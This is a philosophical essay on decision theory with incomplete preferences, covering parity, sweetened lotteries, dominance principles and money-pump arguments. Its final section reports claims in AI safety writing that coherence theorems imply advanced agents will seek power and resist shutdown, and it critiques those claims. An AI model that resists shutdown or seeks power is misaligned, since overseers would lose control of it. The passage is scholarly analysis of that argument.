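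Suppose the person from the previous section who puts a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on interest must choose between careers A (10, 0), A⁺ (11, 1) and B (0, 10). They prefer A⁺ to A, but there is a gap between B and each of the other two. Optimization therefore permits none of the three, while Sen's rule excludes A and permits either A⁺ or B.

If preferences are transitive and there are finitely many options, Sen's rule always permits at least one of them. If you start at any option and keep moving to one you prefer, transitivity prevents you from returning to an option you have left. You must therefore stop eventually, and you can stop only at an undominated option. For someone with complete preferences, the two rules permit the same options.

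### What justifies the choice

Sen's rule permits choosing either A⁺ or B but doesn't explain what would make either choice reasonable. Raz thinks the reasons for each career are enough. Someone who becomes a lawyer for the security acts on a good reason, even if they have no reason to choose law *rather than* music.

Raz also thinks that wanting an option can make it rational to choose it. If a pear and a banana are incomparable and you want the pear, he thinks your desire isn't a reason in the comparison but does make choosing the pear rational. Chang objects in *Hard Choices* that this either counts the desire twice or changes the subject. If the desire matters to the choice, it should have counted from the start, and the pear was better all along. If it doesn't matter, bringing it in later replaces the original choice with a different one. Raz could reply that the reasons for the pear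 already justify taking it, and that the desire only explains why you took one justified option and not the other.

Chang thinks a choice can be justified only if some positive relation holds between the options. If one is better, we should choose it. If they are equally good, we can "pick" one arbitrarily and still act as rational agents. If they are incomparable, we can only "plump" for one, which Chang regards as outside rational agency. She thinks this is easy to miss because "not worse" is ambiguous. One option may be not worse than another because a positive relation holds between them, such as being equal or on a par, or only because they cannot be compared.

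Since people choose careers rationally, Chang infers that careers like A and B are on a par rather than incomparable. This is a weak argument for parity, because Raz would accept the premise and deny that rational choice requires a comparison.

Parity also lets Chang give an unusual account of how people go on to choose. Most reasons are "given" to us by facts outside our control, such as a job's pay. When the given reasons are on a par, she thinks, we can create another by committing to some feature of an option. A person who commits to the security of career B gains a new reason to choose B, and may then have most reason to choose it. Unlike a promise, a commitment needs nobody else to accept it, and the person can abandon it a moment later. It also can't override given reasons, so nobody can acquire a reason to maim people just by willing one.

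Committing is optional. Someone can also "drift" into a career because it is the easiest path or will please their parents, and Chang counts this as rational too. ("Law schools are populated with drifters.")

The security of career B was already part of the comparison with A and now counts again, which looks a lot like the double counting that Chang finds in Raz. She answers that reasons differ by source as well as content, so the same fact can supply one reason because of what it is and another because we have put our will behind it. This won't convince readers who doubt that the will can be a source of reasons. But the dispute makes little difference to which careers are permissible. If A⁺ and B are on a par, Sen, Raz and Chang all permit either one, and they disagree about this only if the two are incomparable.

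### A sweetened lottery

Risk makes the choice harder. In a puzzle from Hare, known as "opaque sweetening", you choose between two opaque boxes. A coin toss has put item A in one and item B in the other, and you don't know which is where. A second toss has put a dollar in the right-hand box, and you saw it go in. You have no preference between the two items, and adding a dollar to either doesn't give you one. The question is whether you must take the right-hand box.

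The careers give the same structure. Let B⁺ be an improved version of B that scores (1, 11), and let a fair coin decide which career each act leads to:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened act | A⁺ (11, 1) | B⁺ (1, 11) | (6, 6) |
| Plain act | B (0, 10) | A (10, 0) | (5, 5) |

The person has no preference between the results whichever way the coin lands, because there is a gap between A⁺ and B (heads) and between B⁺ and A (tails). But the sweetened act has an expected total of 6 at every weight and the plain act has 5, so a person who judges lotteries by expected scores prefers the sweetened act. The plain act is dominated if we apply Sen's rule to the lotteries, but not if we apply it to the outcomes in each state.

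Hare gives two arguments for taking the sweetened option. The first is that the dollar counts in favour of the right-hand box, and you know of nothing that counts in favour of the left. The second compares the puzzle with a simpler game with one box, which contains A or B depending on a coin toss. You can take the box with or without an extra dollar, and obviously you should take the dollar. In both games, you have an even chance of A⁺ or B⁺ with the dollar, and an even chance of A or B without it. If these lotteries alone determine what is permissible, you must take the right-hand box in the original puzzle too.

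These arguments lead Hare to a general theory called prospectism, which says that an act is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent completion of the person's preferences. A coherent completion fills in all the gaps in those preferences while keeping every preference the person already has. Every completion ranks A⁺ above A and B⁺ above B, so the sweetened act has the highest expected utility on all of them.

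Prospectism can be stricter than Sen's rule even without risk. Career D from the previous section is undominated, but no weight makes it the best of the three careers. So if completions must also respect preferences between lotteries, prospectism forbids choosing D when A and B are available.

Hare also saw the case for the other side. If you looked inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them, whatever you found. It seems permissible to adopt now an attitude you know you would have if you were fully informed. Hare calls the theory based on this idea deferentialism, and even a review of his later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that it "sounds very well-motivated".

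### Competitiveness

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield reject prospectism. They call an act competitive if, in every state of the world, its outcome is not worse than that of any alternative. Under their principle, Competitiveness, every competitive act is rationally permissible. The plain act is competitive, since its outcome is not worse on either heads or tails. So it is permissible, and prospectism is false.

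The principle applies only when the act chosen does not affect how likely each state is. Without this restriction, someone who hears an air-raid siren could reason that they will either die in the raid or survive it, and that either way they would rather not sit in an uncomfortable shelter.

Against the argument from the dollar, Bales and colleagues describe a charity that offers two boxes to someone who has lost everything in a fire. One box contains a voucher for a shop that sells suits and the other a voucher for a shop that sells casual clothes, and a coin has decided which is where. If the coin landed heads, the charity also put a suit in each box. There is a dollar in the right-hand box in any case:

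| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Suit-shop voucher, suit, dollar | Casual voucher, dollar |
| Left-hand box | Casual voucher, suit | Suit-shop voucher |

The person cannot rank most of these outcomes, but would much rather have the casual voucher together with a suit than anything that includes the other voucher. They should clearly take the left-hand box. Yet the boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand box has a dollar, so listing the reasons item by item, as Hare's argument does, wrongly favors the right-hand box.

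This is a good objection to that argument, but not to prospectism. In the charity case the two boxes offer different lotteries over complete outcomes, and prospectism can allow that the left-hand box is much better.

Bales and colleagues reply to the one-box argument by changing the odds. Suppose the single box holds A if a die lands on six and B otherwise. You should still take the dollar. But if we use the die in the two-box game, the lotteries no longer match. The right-hand box offers a 1/6 chance of A⁺ and a 5/6 chance of B⁺, while the left-hand box offers a 5/6 chance of A and a 1/6 chance of B. Prospectism now permits taking either. They conclude that you must take the dollar in the one-box game because it leaves you better off in every state, which isn't so with two boxes.

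How easily the verdict changes depends on how large the gaps are. In the careers example, let p be the chance of heads. At a weight of 0.4 on interest, the sweetened act has an expected total of 7 − 2p and the plain act 4 + 2p, so the sweetened act is ahead when p is below 0.75. At a weight of 0.6, the totals are 5 + 2p and 6 − 2p, so it is ahead when p is above 0.25. This person therefore prefers the sweetened act whenever p is between 0.25 and 0.75. If we allow *every* utility function that fits someone's ranking of the outcomes, as Hare does, the slightest imbalance in the odds makes the plain act permissible. This sensitivity to the odds seems a fair complaint about Hare's version, but a smaller set of utility functions avoids it.

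### Does the state matter?

In 2014, Miriam Schoenfield defended a principle much like Competitiveness. On her principle, if only value matters and you are certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, you aren't required to choose one over the other. The principle is attractive because the point of choosing well under risk is to get good outcomes, and here you know that the sweetened act won't get you a better one.

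Wlodek Rabinowicz replies in *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz, that a relation can hold between the outcomes of two acts in every state without holding between the acts themselves. Suppose you can bet a dollar on heads or on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so their outcomes are unequal. But before the toss the two bets are equally good. So we can't assume that one act is not better than another just because its outcome is not better in any state.

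Rabinowicz also gives a positive argument, which adds a third act that leads to A on heads and B on tails. This act differs from the plain act only in which result goes with which side of a fair coin, and it is hard to see why that should matter, so the two acts are equally good. The sweetened act is better than the third act in both states, since A⁺ is better than A and B⁺ is better than B. By transitivity, it is also better than the plain act.

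A friend of Competitiveness will deny that swapping the results leaves the value of an act unchanged. In reply, Rabinowicz looks at what happens when we fill in the gaps. On any complete ranking that places A⁺ above A and B⁺ above B, the plain act can have the better result in at most one state. When it does, the order must be A⁺, A, B⁺, B or else B⁺, B, A⁺, A. The plain act then wins one state by the distance from second place to third, and the sweetened act wins the other by the distance from first place to fourth. With the weights in the careers example, we can also put numbers on this:

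| Weight on interest | Sweetened minus plain, heads | Sweetened minus plain, tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1 | +3 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.6 | +3 | −1 |

People who disagree about the weights will hope for different sides of the coin, but they will all choose the sweetened act. On any of these weights, if the act would leave me worse off when the coin lands one way, it would leave me better off by a larger amount when the coin lands the other way.

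Ralf Bader reached the same conclusion in 2018 from stochastic dominance. This principle requires you to prefer a lottery if, for every possible outcome, it gives you at least as great a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a greater chance. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also defend it, and they try to show what goes wrong if we look only at how outcomes compare in each state. Suppose we prefer one act to another whenever its outcome is never worse and sometimes better. Now take three acts and three equally likely states:

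| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act P | A⁺ | B | A |
| Act Q | A | A⁺ | B |
| Act R | B | A | A⁺ |

P is better than Q in state 1, and there are gaps between their outcomes in the other two states, so we prefer P to Q. By the same reasoning, we prefer Q to R because Q is better in state 2, and R to P because R is better in state 3. These preferences form a cycle, even though all three acts offer the same lottery.

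Competitiveness itself does not have this result, because it permits acts but never requires them. But Bales and colleagues also find it plausible that we must choose a competitive act if some acts are competitive and others are not. Applied to these acts two at a time, this stronger principle requires us to choose P over Q, Q over R, and R over P.

The same acts also raise a problem for prospectism. Suppose all of Q's outcomes were better by 0.1 on both dimensions. Q would then offer a better lottery than P, so prospectism would require Q. But P's outcome would still be better in state 1, and Q's would not be better in any state. Ryan Doody objects to prospectism on these grounds in *Parity, prospects, and predominance* (2019), arguing that a requirement to choose an option that can't turn out better and may turn out worse violates a dominance principle. Doody's principle permits choosing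 P but doesn't require it, which is enough to avoid the circle.

Being required to choose Q is certainly odd. But before the improvement, this complaint could be made against anyone who chose Q over P, R over Q, or P over R. A complaint that applies all the way round a circle of identical lotteries isn't a good guide to which lottery is better. For gaps that come from weighing one consideration against another, the case for the sweetened act seems stronger to me.

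There may be no acceptable way to fill in some gaps, and Rabinowicz's reply doesn't work for those. Suppose the outcomes are the painful deaths of your mother and your father, and the "sweetened" versions are slightly less painful. Perhaps it is wrong to prefer either death and also wrong to be indifferent between them. It still seems that swapping which outcome goes with heads and which with tails shouldn't matter if the coin is fair, but it also seems that two acts must be incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable in every state. Rabinowicz calls this conflict a paradox and admits to having no solution.

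### Negative Dominance

Someone who takes the sweetened act can still accept a weaker principle about outcomes, which Lederman calls Negative Dominance: if a person prefers lottery f to lottery g, they prefer some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g. Preferring the sweetened act satisfies this principle because A⁺ is preferable to A, even though the two never occur in the same state.

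For complete preferences the principle is hardly controversial. It then amounts to saying that if every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f, g is at least as good as f. With gaps, it conflicts with the usual multi-utility representation. Consider someone whose weights on interest run from 0.3 to 0.7, and who can have either a sure career that scores (4, 4) or a coin toss between A and B. (With the narrower range of 0.4 to 0.6, A and B would each be preferable to the sure career, since neither total ever falls below 4.)

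| Option | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 3 | 7 |
| B (0, 10) | 7 | 3 |
| Coin toss between A and B, (5, 5) on average | 5 | 5 |
| Sure career (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

This person prefers the toss to the sure career, (4, 4), because 5 is more than 4 at every weight. They would therefore pay a little to replace it with a coin toss between A and B, even though they prefer neither A nor B to the sure career.

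Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* shows that the problem does not depend on sets of utility functions. Mira collects matchsticks and marbles, and always wants more of each. But she has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two of one to gain four of the other. She values the tenth marble about as much as the fourth, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk as such. We can write her gains and losses as (matchsticks, marbles), so that (0, 0) means keeping what she has.

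1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0), since only matchsticks are at stake and she expects to break even. She is likewise indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and the roll of a four-sided die that gives each of those four results an equal chance.
3. Now improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4), and (0, −4) to (4, −4). Both changes add something she wants and take nothing away. By independence, she prefers the improved roll to (0, 0).
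4. Two results of the improved roll, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is exactly as good to her as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, and an even chance of them is exactly as good as (4, −2).
5. By independence again, the improved roll is exactly as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2). So Mira prefers this coin toss to what she has, although she prefers neither of its results. That violates Negative Dominance.

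Besides transitivity, the argument assumes independence, gaps for trades in both directions, and that more of either good is better. It also assumes what Lederman calls Unidimensional Expectations, the principle that a lottery whose results differ on only one dimension is exactly as good as its average result. Together, these assumptions are inconsistent with Negative Dominance. Nobody will want to deny that more of either good is better, so we must reject either Negative Dominance or one of the other assumptions.

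If Mira's preferences were complete, there would be no conflict, because she prefers an even chance of the two trades to what she has and so would prefer at least one of the trades to what she has. But anyone who found the earlier cases convincing would be reluctant to accept completeness. A weaker requirement would allow gaps in her preferences for trades in one direction only, so that Mira might be unable to rank gaining matchsticks for marbles but could always rank gaining marbles for matchsticks. It is hard to see what would justify treating the two directions differently.

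**Unidimensional Expectations.** Denying that anyone rational values marbles as Mira does would not remove the conflict. Lederman proves that it returns on much weaker assumptions, which allow for risk aversion and for caring less about each extra marble. Independence and Negative Dominance are compatible if the person ranks one lottery above another only when the first has a higher expected utility on *every* utility function on which more of each good is better. But this requires far more incompleteness than most defenders of gaps want. Such a person would have a gap between one marble for certain and a 99 per cent chance of a thousand marbles, because some of those functions assign no extra utility to any marble after the first.

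**Independence.** Lederman considers rejecting independence and shows that Negative Dominance is then consistent with stochastic dominance, and with valuing a lottery at its average result whenever the person can rank all its possible results against one another. But Mira can then be indifferent between (0, 0) and each of two lotteries, yet not between (0, 0) and a coin toss that decides which of them she plays. People who reject independence usually do so because mixing lotteries can change the worst that might happen. Lederman doesn't think that explanation works here, and says that these failures of independence need a new justification. We also could no longer use the multi-utility theorem, which assumes independence, and Lederman has not found a simple formula to replace it.

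Giving up **Negative Dominance** keeps the standard theory but leaves a preference that is hard to explain. Suppose Mira cannot rank either of the two trades against keeping what she has. We then offer to toss a coin to decide which trade she gets, and she prefers the toss to keeping what she has. She has no special liking for coins, and she will end up with one of the trades she could not rank. Lederman finds this preference "baseless, and bizarre".

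Francis and Gustafsson answer with an example about job offers. You can take $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if you value money and holidays linearly, the sure offer is better in both respects. You might well prefer it, even if you couldn't rank it against either of the other packages alone. They think you should care about the money and the holidays, and that Negative Dominance puts too much weight on whether one package is better overall.

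This is persuasive, though it helps to ask what kind of gap is involved. Suppose the correct weight on interest is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, but the person choosing between the coin toss and the sure career doesn't know exactly what it is. At any weight in that range, at least one of A and B has a total of 5 or more, and so is better than (4, 4). The person can't tell which, but they know that the toss is worth taking, and the hidden ranking satisfies Negative Dominance. Much the same holds if the weight is vague, since it is then true that at least one of A and B is better than (4, 4), though not true of either in particular. But if A and B are each incomparable with (4, 4), neither is better than it, and Lederman's question about what could explain the preference for the toss is much harder to answer.

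## Choosing in sequence: whether gaps can be exploited

Sen's rule lets a person take either A⁺ or B, and someone who chooses only once gives up nothing they prefer to what they take. But a series of permitted choices might add up to a loss. A money pump is a sequence of offers that leads a person to pay for something they could have kept for free. If gaps in a person's preferences expose them to money pumps, that may be a reason to think rational preferences have no gaps.

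The first published money pump, from 1955, exploits preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A dean offers you a full professorship at $5,000. You prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and you prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps you have your first contract again and $60 less.

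If you know all three offers in advance, you can see that accepting the second will lead you to accept the third. So you stop after one swap, with a job you prefer to the original. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) describes how foresight stops the standard pump, then constructs one that works even on people with foresight, because the exploiter is persistent. Pumps that work despite foresight are the ones that matter, since people with nothing wrong with their preferences can still lose money to someone better informed.

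### A pump that permits a loss

This example again uses careers A and B and someone whose weight on interest runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Each minus sign stands for a small fee that lowers a career's total by 0.1 at every weight.

| Option | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| A⁻ | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| A⁻⁻ | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| B | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| B⁻ | 5.9 | 3.9 |

The person prefers A to A⁻, A⁻ to A⁻⁻ and B to B⁻, and has a gap between every version of A and every version of B.

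Chang suggested the simplest pump in 1997. Someone who holds A may swap it for B, and may then pay to swap B for A⁻. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but making both leaves them with A⁻ when they could have kept A. A person who ranked A and B as exactly equal would refuse the second swap, because they would prefer B to A⁻.

The pump only permits the loss, though. The person may keep A, or swap once and stay with B. If they tossed a fair coin at each step, they would end up with A⁻ a quarter of the time. An exploiter might therefore end up having traded B for A and earned nothing. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and agrees that it is a poor scheme for getting anyone's money. But he thinks that making both swaps is irrational, and he asks which of the two was the mistake:

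1. Giving up A and then taking A⁻ is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If a sequence is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in it is irrational.
3. The second choice is not. By then A is gone, and the person has no preference between A⁻ and B.
4. So the first choice is irrational, at least if the person goes on to take A⁻.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person will in fact do later. So giving up A is irrational even if they would have stayed with B.

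The result is a precautionary rule that you should take an option now if the alternative is a later choice between a soured version of it and something you don't prefer to the soured version. The rule stops the simple pump because a person who follows it keeps A.

### A pump that forces a loss

Gustafsson then builds a pump that uses the rule to exploit the person who follows it. The person starts with A and receives up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the sequence, and the person knows all of this from the start.

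| Offer | If they accept | If they decline |
|---|---|---|
| First | A⁻ | Second offer |
| Second | A⁻⁻ | Third offer |
| Third | B | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | B⁻ | They keep A |

The person reasons backwards from the last offer:

- **Fourth offer.** There is a gap between A and B⁻, so they might choose either.
- **Third offer.** They can have B now, or go on to a choice between B⁻ and A. They don't prefer A to B⁻, so the precautionary rule tells them to take B.
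- **Second offer.** Since they would take B next, the choice is in effect between A⁻⁻ and B. There is a gap here too, and they might choose either.
- **First offer.** They can have A⁻ now, or go on to what is in effect a choice between A⁻⁻ and B. They don't prefer B to A⁻⁻, so the rule tells them to take A⁻.

They pay at once, although they could have kept A by declining everything. This time the exploiter takes no risk. Gustafsson adds that a longer version of the scheme can extract a large sum if the preferences are robust enough.

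Gustafsson shows that this reasoning doesn't need the assumption it seems to make, that the person would still choose sensibly, and trust themselves to, at a point they could reach only by choosing irrationally. Suppose the person could reach the last three offers without any irrational choice. They would then be rational throughout, and the rule would forbid declining the third offer, so they could not reach the fourth rationally, which contradicts the supposition. The same kind of contradiction then rules out rationally reaching the third offer, and finally the second, so the only rational choice is to accept the first.

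### What the argument assumes

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep gaps must reject one of its assumptions:

| Assumption | What it says | Is it contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | A rational person predicts their later choices and allows for them | Mildly, given the restriction just described |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free | Rarely |
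| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences that make an otherwise rational person pay in this way are irrational | Yes: the fault may lie in how the person chooses |
| Insensitivity to souring | A gap survives a slight souring of at least one option | No: Gustafsson stipulates it |
| Symmetry | If a gap survives a souring on one side, it survives one on the other | Only at the edges of gaps |
| Single sourings | Giving up A and then taking A⁻ is irrational | Rarely |
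| Rational decomposition | An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, belief or preference | Yes |
| Future-choice independence | Later choices do not affect whether an earlier one was rational | Yes |
| Decision-tree separability | Only what a person can still reach matters to what they should do now | Yes, more than any other |

(It also assumes that a situation like the pump is possible, which hardly anyone would deny.)

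Symmetry can fail. The severe rule, which ranks one career above another only if it scores higher on both dimensions, leaves a gap between (10, 0) and (10, 5). The gap remains if the second career is made slightly worse on both dimensions, but not if the first is. This is little help to people who believe in gaps, because the gap between A and B remains when either is made slightly worse, and Gustafsson's argument needs only one forcing pump.

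Future-choice independence is less secure. Gustafsson had argued earlier that giving up A is irrational if you go on to take A⁻ but permissible if you stay with B, and Bader has suggested much the same. On that view, there is no general reason for precaution. Gustafsson now finds it implausible that future choices could settle whether a choice is rational today. That seems right if the person has no idea what they will do, but the rule looks strange when they are certain. It requires someone who knows they will stay with B to refuse to give up A because of an outcome they are sure will not happen.

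Rabinowicz uses a similar case against rational decomposition. Suppose a person gives up A because they are nearly sure they will stay with B, and then, to their surprise, takes A⁻. The first choice was sensible given what they believed, and the second did not go against any preference. The sequence may therefore have been irrational even though neither choice was. Gustafsson answers that we never choose a whole sequence at once. If a sequence is irrational but no choice in it is, the person is never required to choose differently, so the prohibition on the sequence has no practical use.

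### Incomplete or only indeterminate

This last dispute looks different if the person's preferences are indeterminate rather than incomplete. Suppose they have a complete ranking of the careers, but it is indeterminate which weight on interest, from 0.4 to 0.6, is theirs. At any one weight, swapping A for B makes sense only if B is at least as good as A, and then swapping B for A⁻ makes sense only if A⁻ is at least as good as B. Both can't be true, because A⁻ would then be at least as good as A. So one of the two swaps was definitely a mistake, although it is indeterminate which, and rational decomposition still holds. If the person instead has a real gap in their preferences, neither swap conflicts with them.

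Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the standard money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate.

Suppose someone prefers x to y and y to z but does not prefer x to z. If there can be a gap between x and z, they need not swap x for z, so a money pump that depends on this swap may never start. If their ranking must be complete, they either prefer z to x or are indifferent between them. If they prefer z to x, their preferences form a cycle that a pump can exploit. If they are indifferent, we can make x slightly worse and call the result x⁻. They then prefer z to x⁻ but still prefer x⁻ to y and y to z, which is also an exploitable cycle. If it is indeterminate which complete ranking they have, the same reasoning applies to each intransitive ranking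 they might have.

In his book, Gustafsson first argues for completeness, then relies on it to defend transitivity, independence and continuity. If the argument for completeness fails, his arguments for the other three axioms need repair too.

### Letting the past count

The most common response is to deny decision-tree separability. Broome and Chang both allow earlier choices to constrain later ones. This could happen, for example, if commitments can create reasons, as Chang proposes. A person who has given up A for B may then be wrong to swap B for A⁻, even though someone who had never held A could permissibly choose A⁻ over B.

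Gustafsson compares this to worrying about a sunk cost. Once A is gone, the fact that you had it seems irrelevant to whether you should take A⁻ or B. If you regret ending up with A⁻, he thinks, you should regret the first choice, because that is when you turned down something you prefer to it.

One could try to answer him by describing the outcomes more finely, but this works only for people who really care about what they might have had. Such a person may dislike having A⁻ *when they could have kept A*, and so prefer B to that outcome. There would then be no gap at the second step, and the pump would fail. But most people torn between law and music are torn about the careers themselves.

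In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests, more simply, that a chooser with gaps can follow a policy of never choosing an option if they earlier turned down one they prefer to it. In the simple pump, a person who gives up A for B may no longer take A⁻.

This policy never requires anyone to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and that they know the offers in advance and reason backwards. Suppose you can take x now, or go on to a choice between y and z:

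1. If you go on, you don't prefer x to both y and z. Otherwise you would have foreseen this and taken x.
2. The policy could force you to act against a preference only if it excluded y, because you prefer x to y, and left you with z although you prefer y to z.
3. But then, by transitivity, you prefer x to z as well as to y, which contradicts step 1.

This is a good answer to the comparison with sunk costs. People who finish a bad film because they paid for the ticket act against their preferences, whereas a person who refuses A⁻ because they once had A only uses the past to settle a choice that their preferences leave open.

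Still, this answer may not defeat Gustafsson's argument about rationality. If the policy is just a sensible habit, breaking it by taking A⁻ isn't irrational, and his derivation of the precautionary rule still works. To block the derivation at this step, we need the stronger claim that a person who has given up A is *required* not to take A⁻. (Or we can reject rational decomposition, as Rabinowicz does.) Gustafsson makes this point about someone who is certain to follow a tie-breaking rule. That certainty doesn't block the argument, because departing from the rule would have to be irrational, and separability rules that out.

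Rabinowicz took a middle view in 2000, holding that nobody can exploit resolute choosers, who make a plan and stick to it, but that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute. This seems a natural view of ordinary people. Defenders of gaps may then have to accept that some people with gaps in their rankings can be exploited even though they have done nothing else wrong.

### Choosing between whole plans

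In the forcing pump, Thornley's policy forbids A⁻⁻ after the person has declined A⁻, and forbids B⁻ after they have declined B. So they would keep A at the last offer, and may take B at the third. But at the first offer they haven't turned anything down. If they expect to take B later, they are in effect choosing between A⁻ and B, and they might accept A⁻. To prevent this, we have to count A as turned down when they accept A⁻, since they could have had A by declining every offer.

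A rule about whole plans does this directly. The five plans in the pump end in A⁻, A⁻⁻, B, B⁻ and A. The person prefers A to A⁻ and A⁻⁻, and B to B⁻, so the undominated plans are those that end in A or B. They may pick either, provided they don't later depart from it in a way that leaves them with something worse. Petersen (2023) develops a rule of this kind formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, and proves that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies in decision trees of any size.

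Whole plans matter even more when chance is involved. Suppose a fair coin will decide which two jobs are open to someone. On heads they may choose (10, 0) or (0, 8), and on tails (8, 0) or (0, 10). Whichever way the coin lands, there is a gap between the two jobs. There are four plans:

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Average total at 0.4 | Average total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always interest | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | 3.6 | 5.4 |
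| Always security | (0, 8) | (0, 10) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Higher score | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Lower score | (0, 8) | (8, 0) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The lower-score plan is worse than the higher-score plan at every weight, yet a person who waited for the coin to land and then took either job could easily end up following the lower-score plan. Thornley's policy wouldn't prevent this, because the person has turned nothing down by the time the coin lands. A rule that compares whole plans from the start would exclude the lower-score plan.

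This is the puzzle of the sweetened lottery again. Bales and colleagues would presumably permit the lower-score plan, because its result is not worse however the coin lands. Anyone who thought the person should take the sweetened act has the same reason to reject this plan.

### Complete in effect?

Many people suspect that such rules preserve gaps in name only. A person who has traded A for B and must then refuse A⁻ looks just like someone who prefers B to A⁻, so they have arguably filled in the gap.

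An observer couldn't tell someone with a gap from someone with a complete ranking by watching one short sequence of choices, but could by watching several. If a person with a gap starts with A and trades it for B, they must then refuse A⁻, which looks like a preference for B over A⁻. On another day, offered a fresh choice between A⁻ and B, they may take A⁻. No single ranking puts B above A⁻ and A⁻ above B, so to explain both choices the observer needs to know what the person gave up earlier. The observer could also offer A⁺ in exchange for B, since only someone with a gap might refuse.

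The objection is stronger when it concerns everything a person might ever choose. In the coin example, each of the three undominated plans is what someone with one fixed weight on interest would choose: "always interest" if the weight is above 0.556, "always security" if it is below 0.444, and the higher-score plan if it is in between. If the person foresaw many such choices, at many different rates of exchange, a good plan would have to use roughly the same rate to decide them all. (Evren's result makes this exact, under his conditions, if the person can also toss coins to choose between plans.) Someone following such a plan would behave from the start almost as though they had a single utility function.

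People in this debate call such filling-in "trammelling". In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objects that Petersen's rule "just frontloads all the trammelling", making it happen at the first step instead of gradually.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell reach a similar conclusion by treating a chooser with gaps in its preferences as a committee. Wentworth had argued earlier that a market of traders, each maximizing their own utility, can be impossible to exploit even though the market itself is not a utility maximizer. The market's preferences have gaps, and where it ends up depends on where it starts. *Why Not Subagents?* takes up Nate Soares's counterargument that the members would make contracts with one another, which would complete the preferences of the whole.

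The jobs in the coin example show how this could work. Suppose one committee member puts a weight of 0.4 on interest, the other puts 0.6, and either can veto any change. The committee will get (0, 8) on heads and (8, 0) on tails unless both agree to something else. If the coin lands heads, the first member will veto a switch to (10, 0), because it lowers their weighted total from 4.8 to 4. If it lands tails, the second will veto a switch to (0, 10) for the same reason. Before the toss, though, both members expect 4 from the default and 5 from a contract that makes both switches. They should both sign, and the committee will then act as if it had a single weight on interest between 0.444 and 0.556.

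This is a real pressure towards completeness, but it doesn't depend on committees. A single person with gaps prefers the higher-score plan for the same reason. The pressure also doesn't determine which weight to adopt. The person could also pick "always interest", and if that plan were improved slightly, by 0.1 on both dimensions, they would still have no preference between it and the higher-score plan. By the usual test, then, the gap is now between whole plans instead of single jobs.

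How far the gaps get filled in therefore depends on how much the chooser foresees. Someone who foresees all their future options and sticks to one plan would be very hard to distinguish from an expected-utility maximizer. A person who did not expect most of their options could keep choosing in ways that no single ranking explains, and still never choose something worse than an option they knew they could have had.

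### Coherence theorems and artificial agents

Writers on AI safety have often used arguments of this kind to predict how advanced systems will behave. They say that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Because they think sufficiently advanced agents will not do this, they infer that such agents will maximize expected utility. Some then argue that these agents will seek power and resist being shut down.

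Thornley denies that any such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility from four axioms, but doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict a person's probabilities but not their preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. He thinks Omohundro ignored completeness and so mistook any transitive relation for a complete ranking.

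Thornley's title is a little stronger than his argument. We could turn Gustafsson's money pump into a theorem by including its assumptions in the statement, though it would be no more persuasive, since people would still disagree about separability. But Thornley is right that none of the theorems he lists shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must have complete preferences, which is the step the prediction depends on.

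In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define what it means to be invulnerable to money pumps and to be "maximally opportunist". They show that behaviour can have both properties while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. So we can't infer much about an agent's preferences from the fact that nobody manages to exploit it.

Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires completeness. This neither implies nor follows from the prediction that capable AI systems will have complete preferences. Engineers could build very capable systems that fall short of rationality even if he is right, and such systems might end up with complete preferences even if he is wrong, for instance because a single utility function is simpler to build or to learn.

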